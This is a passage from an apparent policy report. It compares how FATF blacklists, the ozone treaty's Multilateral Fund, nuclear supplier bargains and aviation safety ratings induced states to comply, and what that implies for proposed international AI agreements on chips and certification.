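Some of these studies measure different punishments. The 2000 blacklist came with threats of sanctions, whereas FATF now states that it does not ask banks to apply extra checks to grey-listed countries. Between 2011 and 2015, FATF also had an intermediate "dark grey" list with a harsher message. A study that pools these periods averages over threats of very different strength.

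They also measure different kinds of harm. Bank liabilities build up over years, so the total may barely move when new lending slows, while quarterly inflows show the change at once. The number of payments is even more sensitive. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research on monthly payment messages which found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments but sent about as many as before. They also cite research covering 177 countries from 2000 to 2020 that linked grey-listing to lower development aid and less lending from multilateral banks. The fall in aid lasted after countries left the list. But these are correlations, and donors may have cut aid for the same reasons that led FATF to list the country.

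A bank that reads a damning evaluation of a country may also pull out months before the country is listed, in which case comparing the periods just before and just after the listing will miss much of the effect. Estimates of the effect differ even between studies that measure nearly the same thing. Kida and Paetzold's estimate is roughly three to six times as large as Lagarda and Verastegui's.

Listing probably reduces the money flowing into some open emerging economies by enough for their finance ministries to notice. The claim that it drives investors away from listed countries in general is much less well supported.

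None of these studies can measure the harm that governments avoided by reforming before FATF listed them. The countries with the most to lose from a listing had the strongest reason to reform early. If they did, the listed countries were those that banks could hurt least, and their losses understate the harm a listing could do.

The threat may also work even if little punishment would follow. Case-Ruchala and Nance concluded in 2024 that the lists are a "rational myth", meaning that governments reform because they expect financial harm, whether or not it would come. One official, for example, told the political scientist J. C. Sharman that the prospect of blacklisting concentrated policymakers' minds like "a gun to the head".

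### Coercion and imitation

Nershi argues that the original blacklist was coercion by powerful states, with markets playing a secondary role. FATF members told their banks to take special care with blacklisted countries, which made that business more expensive, and then threatened harsher measures. Banks that withdrew were responding more to their own governments' orders than to new information about risk. The Philippine law, the meeting in the US Treasury and the sanctions on Nauru fit this account.

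It fits today's grey list less well. American rules do not require banks to apply extra checks to every customer connected with a country just because that country is grey-listed. The European Union does require this for countries on its own high-risk list, to which it usually adds the ones FATF has grey-listed. Market enforcement is therefore partly indirect coercion by governments, which fine banks for having dubious clients and so make banks afraid to take them on.

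Sharman has argued that imitation also helps explain the spread. A government that is unsure what a respectable financial system needs may copy the laws of countries that seem to have one, whether or not those laws suit its circumstances. Niger, one of the poorest countries in the world, set up and staffed a financial intelligence unit that had received no reports after 18 months. Niger may have been imitating other countries, but it may also have created the unit only to satisfy FATF.

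Fear and imitation are also hard to tell apart in the statistics. Nershi notes that countries changed their laws after seeing what happened to others that were blacklisted, so similar laws can look like copying when each government is trying to stay off the list. Pursiainen (2022) found that countries' general attitudes towards multilateral cooperation explained more of the change than the lists did, which would suggest that persuasion or imitation mattered more than punishment.

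None of these studies tests all four explanations on the same data, but the order of events offers some evidence. Persuasion and technical help were enough for FATF's members and many early adopters, but not for states that profited from secrecy, most of which complied within months of a credible threat. The threat has since become milder and states have kept complying, perhaps because they still expect banks to punish them. The secretariat's explanation therefore fits some states but is seriously incomplete for the most resistant ones.

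### Laws on paper, and who pays for them

FATF has been far better at spreading laws than at getting governments to enforce them. Nershi reports that 96 per cent of states comply fully or largely with the requirement to make money laundering a crime. But in October 2026 FATF's president said that evaluators had found low effectiveness in 84 per cent of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

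Rich countries have the same problem. In field experiments that Nershi cites, researchers posed as customers whom firms should have screened for money-laundering risk. The compliance rate was 30 per cent in the United States and 52 per cent in Britain. Nershi also studied trades on cryptocurrency exchanges and found that countries differed widely in how strictly they enforced a new anti-money-laundering rule, which FATF's evaluations did not adequately capture. The round of evaluations that began in late 2025 puts more weight on results, so states may find it harder to pass just by changing their laws.

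Much of the burden falls on poor countries, which have to rewrite criminal law, train regulators and staff new offices, often to protect a financial system that launderers hardly use. Many have never tried a money-laundering case. Nershi describes these rules as something of a luxury good, since FATF based them on the experience of wealthy states. Financial rules can also hurt trade. Morse (2020), in *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, found that the banking rules large economies adopted after the 2008 financial crisis unintentionally reduced trade finance in weaker economies, and that international financial cooperation is associated with significant falls in exports.

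FATF has started to respond. In October 2026, its members agreed to give low-capacity countries more support and to adapt those countries' evaluations to the risks they face, without lowering the standards.

This record supports both sides of the dispute between Chayes and Chayes, who blamed broken promises on a lack of capacity, and Downs and colleagues, who blamed a lack of enforcement. Niger's idle office, which needed work and trained staff, is an example of missing capacity. American firms that accept suspicious customers already have the expertise to comply, so their failures are better explained by weak enforcement.

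### What an AI version would need

Some designs for AI agreements would copy FATF, with access to computing power in place of access to banks. This would work only under the conditions that made FATF's threat effective: nearly every state wants the service, private companies can withhold it, and those companies trust the assessors' judgement.

Demand for AI chips and cloud computing is strong and growing, but payments are harder to do without. A country makes payments every day, and a rival payment system is of little use until its trading partners join too, whereas a chip from a rival supplier works on its own. Chips also last for years, so a state that loses access to new ones can keep using those it has. The threat is therefore to future growth, which a government facing an election may discount heavily. Cloud computing is closer to banking, because the provider can cut off a customer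 at once. But a country that wants to use AI without training frontier models can download a capable model and run it on modest hardware.

Chip companies could act as private gatekeepers, as banks do. The supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than international banking, so the few companies involved would be easier to organise than thousands of banks, but they have less incentive to refuse customers. A bank gives up a small partner because the possible fine is larger than the profit. A chip company that refuses a customer only loses the sale, unless its government makes it liable for what the customer does. If officials decide each sale through export licences, the state becomes the gatekeeper and relies on coercion, which would cause the kind of resentment that the first blacklist did. And if Case-Ruchala and Nance are right about banks, a chip company with good information about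 individual buyers might pay little attention to a list of countries.

AI is furthest behind in having credible assessors. FATF's evaluators have detailed standards, a handbook of nearly 200 pages and more than thirty years of practice. AI safety has no agreed standard to evaluate against, and few governments have testing offices. Assessors could start by checking something easier, such as whether a state has a law requiring testing and an office able to enforce it. FATF's experience suggests that many states would pass such an assessment without changing much in practice. That might be tolerable in a country with no frontier AI developer, but in a country that has one, an unenforced law would not reduce the main danger.

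FATF also began with agreement among the states that dominated international banking, the G7 countries and their partners. They spent a decade applying the rules to one another before imposing them on anyone else. China and Russia later joined FATF instead of setting up a rival body. An AI body that included the United States but not China would face a competing supplier from the start, and the states it listed could turn to China instead.

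Even with both countries as members, such a body would have little power over either. FATF's members adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026, but no bank could cut off the American financial system in response to a bad report. The FATF model is better suited to bringing countries such as Kenya or Vietnam into an agreement that the leading AI states have already made.

A new AI body would also lack FATF's reputation. Governments take the grey list seriously partly because they know what happened to the countries on the first blacklist. When a state first defied the AI body, other governments would watch to see whether chip and cloud companies actually refused to serve it.

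## Histories of earlier treaties: ozone, nuclear power and aviation

FATF can offer a reluctant government little except the chance to stay off its lists. Other agreements have offered money, technology or market access, and people who design AI agreements often cite three of them. Under the ozone treaty, rich countries paid poorer ones to comply. Nuclear suppliers offered reactors and training to states that accepted inspections. In aviation, the United States and the European Union restrict flights from countries that do not supervise their airlines properly.

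### Ozone: the trade ban came before the money

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs were then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The evidence was inconclusive for years, and many governments did nothing. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which set a timetable for cutting the production and use of CFCs.

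Members also agreed to restrict trade with non-members. They would stop importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, and they planned to ban imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. According to an archived government briefing by the Global Atmosphere Division, a non-member could escape some of these restrictions if it reported by 31 March 1993 that it fully complied with the Protocol's controls on production and trade, and supplied supporting data. The restrictions therefore gave states a reason to adopt the rules even if they did not want to join.

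The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years if they used under 300 grams of ozone-depleting chemicals per person each year, but made only a general promise of subsidies and help with replacement technology. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) reports that many developing countries did not believe these terms would enable them to meet their targets. China and India refused to join unless industrialised countries paid the extra costs. Industrialised countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88 per cent of the CFCs.

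The refusal put the treaty at risk. China and India used a small fraction of the world's CFCs, but they had 35 per cent of its population. By 1989 China had twelve factories making the chemicals and India had four. Even if China, India, Indonesia and Brazil had kept to the Protocol's looser limits, their growing demand would have doubled CFC production from its 1986 level.

China proposed an international fund at a conference in London in 1989. At their June 1990 meeting in London, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, strengthen the rules on transferring substitute technology to developing countries, and end CFC production by 2000. China joined the protocol in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Pfluger writes that both countries signed at the 1990 meeting, but the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*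 lists them among 42 states that attended without being parties.

### What the Multilateral Fund pays for

The Fund covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs of complying that its executive committee accepts. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee. The costs can include new equipment, patents, training and early factory closures, as well as higher running costs for a limited period. The committee subtracts any savings.

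Suppose a hypothetical refrigerator factory spends $600,000 on new equipment and $50,000 on training. The new coolant adds $100,000 a year to its running costs, but the new machines save $30,000 a year. If the committee counts running costs for two years, the incremental cost is $600,000 + $50,000 + 2 × ($100,000 − $30,000) = $790,000. The Fund does not pay for the share of a factory that belongs to a company from a rich country, so if such a company owned a quarter of this one, the grant would fall to $592,500. The committee also applies cost-effectiveness limits, which cap what it will pay per kilogram of chemical eliminated.

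These grants have cost donors fairly little. The Multilateral Fund's budget was $160 million for 1991–93, then between $450 million and $573 million for each three-year period until 2023, and is $965 million for 2024–26. By 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion, and the Fund had approved $4.49 billion in spending and paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. Countries that used larger amounts of the chemicals received more than ten times as much as those that used very little, so most of the money went where it could prevent the most damage.

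A grant calculated this way leaves a country about as well off as if it had never joined. It removes a reason to refuse but adds no reward, so the country needs some other reason to join, such as the trade ban or concern about ozone. This may be why the Fund worked well alongside the ban, which made staying out expensive.

The same method would suit some AI obligations much better than others. A government that sets up an AI testing office can bill donors for salaries and computers. But nobody can calculate the incremental cost to a country of agreeing not to train a powerful model, because the model's value depends on what it could have done and who else would have had one.

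Donors also have to renew the money every three years. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports that in July 2026 members discussed an expert panel's first estimate of the funding needed for 2027–29, ahead of their meeting in November. A developing country that joins has to trust that future donor governments will keep paying after it has closed its factories. Since the late 1990s, donors have usually paid in instalments, checking a country's progress before releasing the next one.

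### Why China and India joined

Shared science had most influence on the countries that wrote the ozone treaty. The ozone hole alarmed rich governments and pushed them to act. In China, too, scientists persuaded politicians that the problem mattered, and the government sent observers to ozone talks in 1986, but it still wanted to be paid. Pfluger quotes a spokesman for the Chinese environment agency who said, before China joined, that China's people would suffer most from ozone loss because they were a fifth of humanity. The spokesman added that the call for modernisation was "so irresistible" that China would go on producing the chemicals.

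India's government was more reluctant. Two-thirds of the businesses that used the chemicals were small or informal, and officials did not know how to find them all, let alone convert them. Indian environmental scientists preferred to spend their limited money on local pollution. The government also feared depending on foreign companies for substitutes, especially interim ones that India would later have to replace.

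That fear proved reasonable. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many products, but they trap heat in the atmosphere, and members agreed in 2016 to phase them down too. An opinion article in The Hindu objected to the proposal at the time, partly because the United States was offering India the same financial and technical help it had promised the first time. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat has since set out terms under which factories that switched to HFCs can claim incremental costs again, so they do not bear the cost of a second conversion alone.

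The Fund appealed to China partly because it suited several domestic interests. Refrigerator exporters wanted to keep selling to members, and smaller companies that sold only at home had little reason to convert until they were paid to. The environment agency, which was weak and short of money, gained staff training and influence by running the Fund's projects. India had no comparable group pressing it to join. Pfluger concludes that it joined because this was the best way to get aid and avoid trade sanctions.

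The order of events helps separate the effect of the money from that of the trade ban. From 1987 to 1990 the Protocol included a ban but no fund, and both countries stayed out, so the threat alone was not enough, at least while most of the ban had yet to take effect. The Protocol never had a fund without a ban, so nobody can tell whether the money would have worked on its own. India joined six months before members were due to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members. Fear of the ban may explain that timing, but it could also be a coincidence.

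All of this depended on cheap substitutes. DuPont, the largest American producer, at first complained that replacing CFCs was unrealistic, but it and other companies developed alternatives fairly quickly. Consumers did not care which coolant their refrigerators used as long as it worked. Without substitutes, the incremental cost would have included giving up refrigeration, which $160 million could not have covered.

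Pfluger considers the side payments the dominant factor for both countries. This is plausible, but it rests on published accounts of the negotiations, which cannot show how much weight each cabinet gave to each consideration. Pfluger also doubts that the same combination of threats, payments and substitutes will often recur. Narrow AI systems could replace general-purpose models in some uses, but nobody has a safe substitute that does everything a frontier model does.

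### Nuclear power: help in exchange for inspections

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Four years later, governments founded the IAEA to promote nuclear power and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, turned this into a bargain. Five states could keep their nuclear weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament. All other members renounced nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting for nuclear material. Article IV confirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

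The United States saw early on that exports could give it influence. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) quotes a 1957 National Security Council report that predicted American leadership in civilian nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards. The Soviet Union similarly used fuel supplies to control its allies' nuclear programmes.

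At first, suppliers usually required safeguards only on what they sold. A country outside the NPT could run an inspected reactor with foreign help and an uninspected one nearby. In 1978 the United States began to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, adopted the same condition in 1992, 35 years after the IAEA was founded. By then India, Israel and Pakistan had acquired the means to build nuclear weapons.

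The IAEA also runs a technical cooperation programme, which gives countries equipment, training and expert advice for uses such as medicine, farming and electricity. An American official presented this as a benefit of the non-proliferation regime in a speech, *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* (Ford, 2018). Countries might indeed share technology less freely if they feared that recipients would build bombs. But the programme is a weaker inducement to sign the NPT because it is open to IAEA members that haven't joined the treaty, including Pakistan, which receives help from it.

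*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines the IAEA and four other security arrangements for lessons about AI, and concludes that agreements share benefits to encourage participation. Its case studies show that agreements offer such benefits, but it is harder to establish whether the benefits persuade states to join.

An offer of nuclear technology seems to have persuaded North Korea to join the NPT, but the country did not comply with the treaty. It joined in 1985, the year the Soviet Union agreed to help it build a power reactor, and membership was reportedly a condition of the deal. Construction of the Soviet reactor never began. North Korea had already secretly started building its own reactor, which could produce plutonium for weapons, and it did not formally tell the IAEA about it until 1992. By then, according to the agency's analysis, North Korea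 had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

Argentina and Brazil are more encouraging examples. Both had resisted the NPT for decades as discriminatory, and both depended on foreign suppliers. In 1991 they agreed to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards, and they joined the NPT later in the decade. But both countries had also returned to civilian government during the 1980s and begun to settle their rivalry. The suppliers' pressure may have helped, though the two governments had good reasons of their own to change policy.

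### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Nuclear assistance may persuade a state to accept inspections, but it also teaches that state's engineers skills they could use in a weapons programme. Fuhrmann (2009) tested this in *Spreading Temptation* with more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete it, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood.

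Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that states were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they had received IAEA technical assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the processes that produce, use and reprocess reactor fuel. This is particularly awkward for the bargain because the agency that provided the assistance also checks for diversion.

Both results could partly reflect which countries asked for help and which ones suppliers chose to help. A government that already wanted a bomb had good reason to request training that would bring one closer. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann found that suppliers used nuclear assistance mainly to strengthen strategic relationships, and very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided their choices. An ally with a dangerous neighbour might well receive more help and also have a stronger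 reason to want nuclear weapons.

Miller studied power reactors rather than agreements. The table shows how often countries began to pursue nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2000. A country-year is one country observed for one year, and the number of programmes is calculated from Miller's percentages.

| Situation | Country-years | Weapons programmes begun | Annual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
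| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| No reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Countries with working reactors were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons programme. Countries with reactors either working or under construction were more than twice as likely to start one as countries with neither, but this result rests on four cases. Miller ran nine regressions that controlled for different combinations of wealth, industry and political circumstances. Nuclear power was associated with a lower chance of pursuing weapons in seven of them, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of the nine. With so few weapons programmes in the data, the regressions could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction.

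Miller suggests two reasons why reactors did not lead to more bombs. Reactors attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, which makes a parallel weapons programme harder to hide. They also make a country vulnerable to sanctions, because a government caught building a bomb could lose the fuel for its power stations. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Some governments, including those of Israel and Iraq, avoided both problems by pursuing weapons in secret without a power programme.

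Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civilian nuclear cooperation can often hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons. Miller's figures are not strong evidence of the opposite, at least for power reactors.

Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted many kinds of cooperation agreement, and more than 20 countries in the data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Training gives people knowledge that the supplier cannot take back, whereas a power reactor needs fuel and maintenance for decades, so the supplier keeps some control. If this explains why their findings differ, an AI supplier would keep more influence by selling access to a model it runs on its own computers than by handing over the model's weights.

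These studies can help estimate the risks of offering assistance in exchange for joining the NPT, but none measured whether, or by how much, assistance increased participation. They compare countries' later interest in weapons, and a country could join to get the technology and lose interest in weapons for unrelated reasons.

### India's exemption from the suppliers' rule

For more than 30 years, India challenged the suppliers' willingness to restrict nuclear exports. It never joined the NPT, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. The exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response. India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. Under the group's 1992 rule, members should not have sold India reactors or fuel, because many of its facilities were closed to inspectors.

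In September 2008 the group exempted India from the rule after strong American lobbying. India had agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA safeguards and to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It kept its weapons, and its military facilities stayed closed to inspectors.

This made the bargain look worse to states that had given up nuclear weapons to obtain civilian technology, because India had refused it, built the bomb and received the technology anyway. The suppliers could reply that three decades of exclusion had done India considerable harm, and that inspecting 14 reactors was better than having no agreement. Both arguments have some force. The exclusion was credible enough to hold for a long time, but it ended because India had become too useful as a market and strategic partner to leave out.

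No member left the NPT in response to the exemption, as some might have if it had destroyed the bargain. Pakistan asked the United States for similar treatment and did not get it, although China continued to supply Pakistan with reactors. The damage may have been limited because few countries could expect to be treated like India. A large state excluded from an AI agreement might reasonably expect the suppliers to offer better terms later, but a small state would be unwise to copy India's strategy.

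### Aviation: who can refuse a flight

ICAO sets standards, audits how well states supervise their airlines, and supports states that fall short, as described in its *USOAP CMA Report*. It does not license states, close their airspace, or issue the certification that Ho and colleagues mention in their comparison with aviation. Governments that want to restrict flights from a poorly supervised country have to do it themselves.

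The United States has the best-known system for this. Inspectors from its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), assess whether another country's regulator follows ICAO standards. They look at eight elements of the country's supervision, including its aviation law, technical staff, how it issues licences and whether it fixes the problems it finds. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, they do not assess whether individual airlines are safe.

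A country that passes is in Category 1 and a country that fails is in Category 2. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* sets out what failure means:

- Airlines that already fly to the United States may continue at their current level, with closer American supervision, but may not expand or change their services.
- Airlines from a country with no existing service may not start one.
- Either kind of airline may still offer new flights if it hires the aircraft and crew from an American carrier or from a carrier in a Category 1 country.

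American airlines also have to stop selling seats under their own names on flights operated by the country's airlines. The penalty mainly limits growth, so it hurts most when a country's airlines plan to expand in the American market.

The European Union uses a harsher penalty. According to the European Commission's *EU Air Safety List*, an airline on the list may be banned completely from EU airspace, and the Commission can list every airline from a country whose regulator fails to meet its international obligations. It can also list airlines that do not fly to Europe, to warn travellers. Wood (2026), in *What airlines are on the EU blacklist and what is means*, counted 154 banned airlines in July 2026 and 16 countries whose regulators the EU considered inadequate.

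Neither system needs the consent of the countries it judges, or of ICAO's other members. The threat is also credible, because a government that keeps out badly supervised aircraft protects its own passengers. But American airlines lose partners when the FAA downgrades a country, and the FAA has had to moderate its approach. In 2022 it announced that it would freeze the growth of a country's airlines as soon as it notified the country of serious concerns, before completing a new assessment. It suspended the changes in 2024 to reconsider them after receiving questions.

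### Do downgrades lead to reform?

In a 2022 policy statement in the Federal Register, the FAA reported that two-thirds of the regulators it first assessed had deficiencies, while 90 per cent of the countries with a rating in 2022 were in Category 1. The FAA calls this broad evidence that the programme is effective.

The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. The two figures describe different groups of countries. Since 2013, the FAA has removed countries from the list after four years without flights to the United States, ticket partnerships with American airlines or much contact with the FAA. A Category 2 country whose airlines cannot start flying to the United States is a likely candidate for removal, which raises the share in Category 1 even though no regulator has improved. Aviation has also become safer worldwide for other reasons, and the FAA offers no comparison with similar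 countries that it never assessed.

Some countries have regained the FAA's top safety rating, Category 1, within a few years of losing it. Claims Journal (2012) reported that Israel had regained it after four years. India lost the rating in January 2014 and recovered it about 15 months later. CAPA's *FAA downgrade shows systemic flaws in India's aviation safety oversight* (2014) called the downgrade a major embarrassment for a leading emerging market. Costa Rica had held the top rating since 1996 when the FAA downgraded it in May 2019, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica does not comply with International Civil Aviation Organization safety standards* (2019). It was back in Category 1 by early 2021.

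Thailand took almost ten years to regain Category 1, the FAA's top safety rating. The FAA downgraded the country in 2015 because it had too few technical officers and problems certifying the transport of hazardous goods. The Star's *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025) reports that Thailand resolved a significant safety concern raised by ICAO in 2017 and hoped to satisfy the FAA by 2018, but regained Category 1 only in April 2025. Thailand's incentives may partly explain why it satisfied ICAO sooner. Japan and South Korea, which send many tourists to Thailand, had restricted new Thai flights because of ICAO's concern, while Thai Airways had stopped flying directly to New York and Los Angeles by late 2015 and so had no direct American routes to expand.

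Mexico had much more to lose, since the United States is its airlines' main foreign market, but it still took from May 2021 to September 2023 to regain its safety rating. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023) says the agency sent teams of experts to Mexico several times during that period. The penalty probably gave Mexico a reason to accept help, and the help made reform possible, but one case cannot show whether either would have been enough alone. OPSGROUP notes that the FAA had already downgraded Mexico in 2010, so an earlier reform had not lasted.

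Some countries have remained in Category 2 for years. CAPA listed Bangladesh among the 16 countries in that category in 2014, and the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) still listed it there. According to the Nigeria Civil Aviation Authority's *Nigeria Ready for FAA Category 1 Reassessment* (2026), Nigeria told the FAA in July 2026 that it was ready for a reassessment, while its airline Air Peace was planning direct flights to New York. This timing suggests that the prospect of a particular route can motivate a government more than the rating does.

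European airline bans have had similarly uneven results. The European Commission (2019) found that its list of banned airlines gave other countries a "strong incentive" to improve, though it was evaluating its own programme. Travel Tomorrow reports that the Commission has now removed all Kyrgyz airlines from the list after reforms in Kyrgyzstan. The ban, in place since 2006, may have encouraged those reforms, but for most of two decades it was not enough to bring them about.

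### What three histories can prove

A single case can disprove a general claim. China and India joined the ozone treaty, so large developing countries do not always put growth ahead of a global environmental agreement. North Korea joined the NPT and kept building its reactor, so a state that accepts an inducement may still have no intention of complying. India obtained nuclear technology without giving up its weapons, so an exclusion that suppliers describe as firm may be negotiable.

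Single cases are much less useful for measuring how much each inducement contributed. In the ozone case, the trade ban, the Fund, better science and new substitutes all arrived within about five years. China and India reached the same decision despite different domestic politics, which makes it more likely that something they had in common mattered, such as the Fund or the ban. But both also had access to cheap substitutes, and two countries are too few to separate these explanations.

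People also tend to cite treaties that worked. A fairer test would compare all treaties that offered states money or technology, including those that few states joined or that achieved little, to see whether larger offers went with more participation. The FAA's downgrades come closest to such a test because they imposed roughly the same penalty on dozens of countries. A researcher could compare how quickly those countries reformed with how much each had at stake in the American market.

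The treaties also required very different amounts of change. Replacing a coolant or hiring inspectors costs money but leaves a country no weaker than its neighbours. Giving up nuclear weapons might leave it weaker, and governments that felt threatened were the most likely to cheat or stay out. An AI agreement could involve both kinds of obligation. Rules requiring countries to test models resemble aviation standards, and outside money and expertise might be enough to get countries to adopt them. A ban on training more powerful models would be closer to the NPT, at least for a government that expected such models to determine who wins a war.

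In all three cases, the most powerful participants offered incentives to others after settling the main terms for themselves. Rich countries had already decided to cut CFCs when they agreed to pay China and India, and the FAA enforces standards that the United States helped to write. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated most of the NPT between themselves, and it let both keep their nuclear weapons.

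## Published designs for AI agreements

Several published proposals specify what a state would get for joining an AI agreement and what it would lose by staying out. They borrow from finance, aviation and nuclear power, but differ on what to offer and who could later withdraw it.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would judge how well each country regulates its AI industry and certify countries rather than companies or models. The FAA similarly rates a country's aviation regulator rather than its airlines. The proposal excludes AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

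To earn a certificate, a country might have to license three things:

- models that take more than a set amount of computation to train, for example 10²⁴ FLOP;
- companies that train models with large amounts of compute;
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 AI chips. Their operators would have to account for the chips they buy, protect models from theft, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

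The organisation could not punish anyone itself. Its members would use their own trade laws to refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also ban sales of chips and models to those countries. A country's access to chips would then depend on how it oversees AI, roughly as access to foreign banks can depend on meeting FATF's standards, except that governments themselves would forbid the sales. An exporting government could still block chip sales to a certified country for other reasons.

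Members of an agreement often leave it to one another to punish outsiders. Trager and colleagues therefore propose making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with uncertified countries would risk losing its own certificate. They accept that founding states would find this harder to agree on, and that if a key market left, others could follow. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major states could start the scheme and that their trade rules would give others a reason to apply. As with any trade penalty, the strength of that incentive depends on how much of the market the first members control.

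The import ban would be difficult to enforce, because a customs officer cannot see which model was used to design a car part. It is also unclear which goods the ban would cover. Trager and colleagues say at one point that every country in a product's AI supply chain must have a certificate, and at another that the AI must have been trained in a certified country. Under the second rule, an uncertified country could keep exporting goods that its engineers had designed with a certified country's model, so the ban would do little harm to most countries.

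Trager and colleagues and Scholefield and colleagues both cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues to support the use of trade. The study found that treaties were more likely to achieve their aims if they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement. This evidence is encouraging but indirect. Trade treaties may do well because their members already want to trade, and a treaty's success after states have joined does not show why they joined.

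A certifier also needs a common standard, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) suggests that one is far off. Almost all of the twenty address the same four functions in similar terms, but they differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea use a property of the model itself, together with a numerical threshold. The other 15 rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. An assessor who required a compute threshold in national law would fail most of them. More might pass if the assessor asked whether the regulator could stop a dangerous model, but then a country's ability to buy chips would depend on the assessor's judgement.

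### What suppliers could share

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, set out three kinds of benefit that richer states and companies could offer:

- the resources needed to build AI, including computing power, data, trained engineers and knowledge of training methods;
- access to finished systems, through applications, over the internet or as models that anyone can download;
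- money, such as a share of companies' profits, or dividends from an international fund that owns shares in them.

Dennis and colleagues also identify three motives for sharing AI technology: to speed up growth in poorer countries, to help those countries develop and control their own, and to advance the supplier's foreign policy. Only the last gives a supplier much reason to attach conditions. A donor that wants to reduce poverty has no reason to withhold medical software from a country because it won't sign a safety treaty, but a government that uses access to recruit members does. They cite a 2024 proposal by O'Keefe to recruit members this way, modelled on Eisenhower's offer of nuclear technology. Members would commit to safe development and keep high-risk models away from non-members.

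The value of an offer depends on what the recipient can do with it. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent were online in 2023. Governments there might find cables and electricity a better inducement than a subscription to a frontier model.

States that would give up a lot by joining may want a share of power as well as benefits. Benefit sharing, such as discounted access to a medical model, leaves the balance of power between supplier and recipient roughly unchanged. Power sharing changes that balance, for example by giving another government a frontier model's weights or a veto over how the supplier uses its most powerful systems. The boundary is blurred because a large enough irrevocable payment also makes the recipient more powerful.

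A country with no frontier developer might adopt testing rules in return for ordinary benefits. China would probably want a share of power before it closed its frontier programmes, because otherwise the United States could build the technology, break its promises and leave China with nothing to bargain with. But offering so much for restraint would give a government a reason to start a frontier programme if it expected to be generously rewarded for stopping.

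### Two draft treaties

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty that would let developers build large models unless tests by national AI safety institutes found an unacceptable risk. The government concerned would then have to make the developer pause. The institutes would also set the treaty's compute threshold, which the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed put anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computation those customers use.

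The paper considers benefit sharing and trade the most promising inducements, but its list of treaty provisions includes neither. The draft treaty offers a state little beyond the safety that comes from other states' restraint, which the state could enjoy without signing. The treaty also would not exempt a joint international laboratory from its rules, so the chance to take part in research banned elsewhere would not be a reason to join.

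Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California include access to AI hardware as an inducement in their draft agreement. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. To buy chipmaking equipment, members would need the consent of both the United States and China, because chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a country could equip a factory, leave the agreement and keep producing chips.

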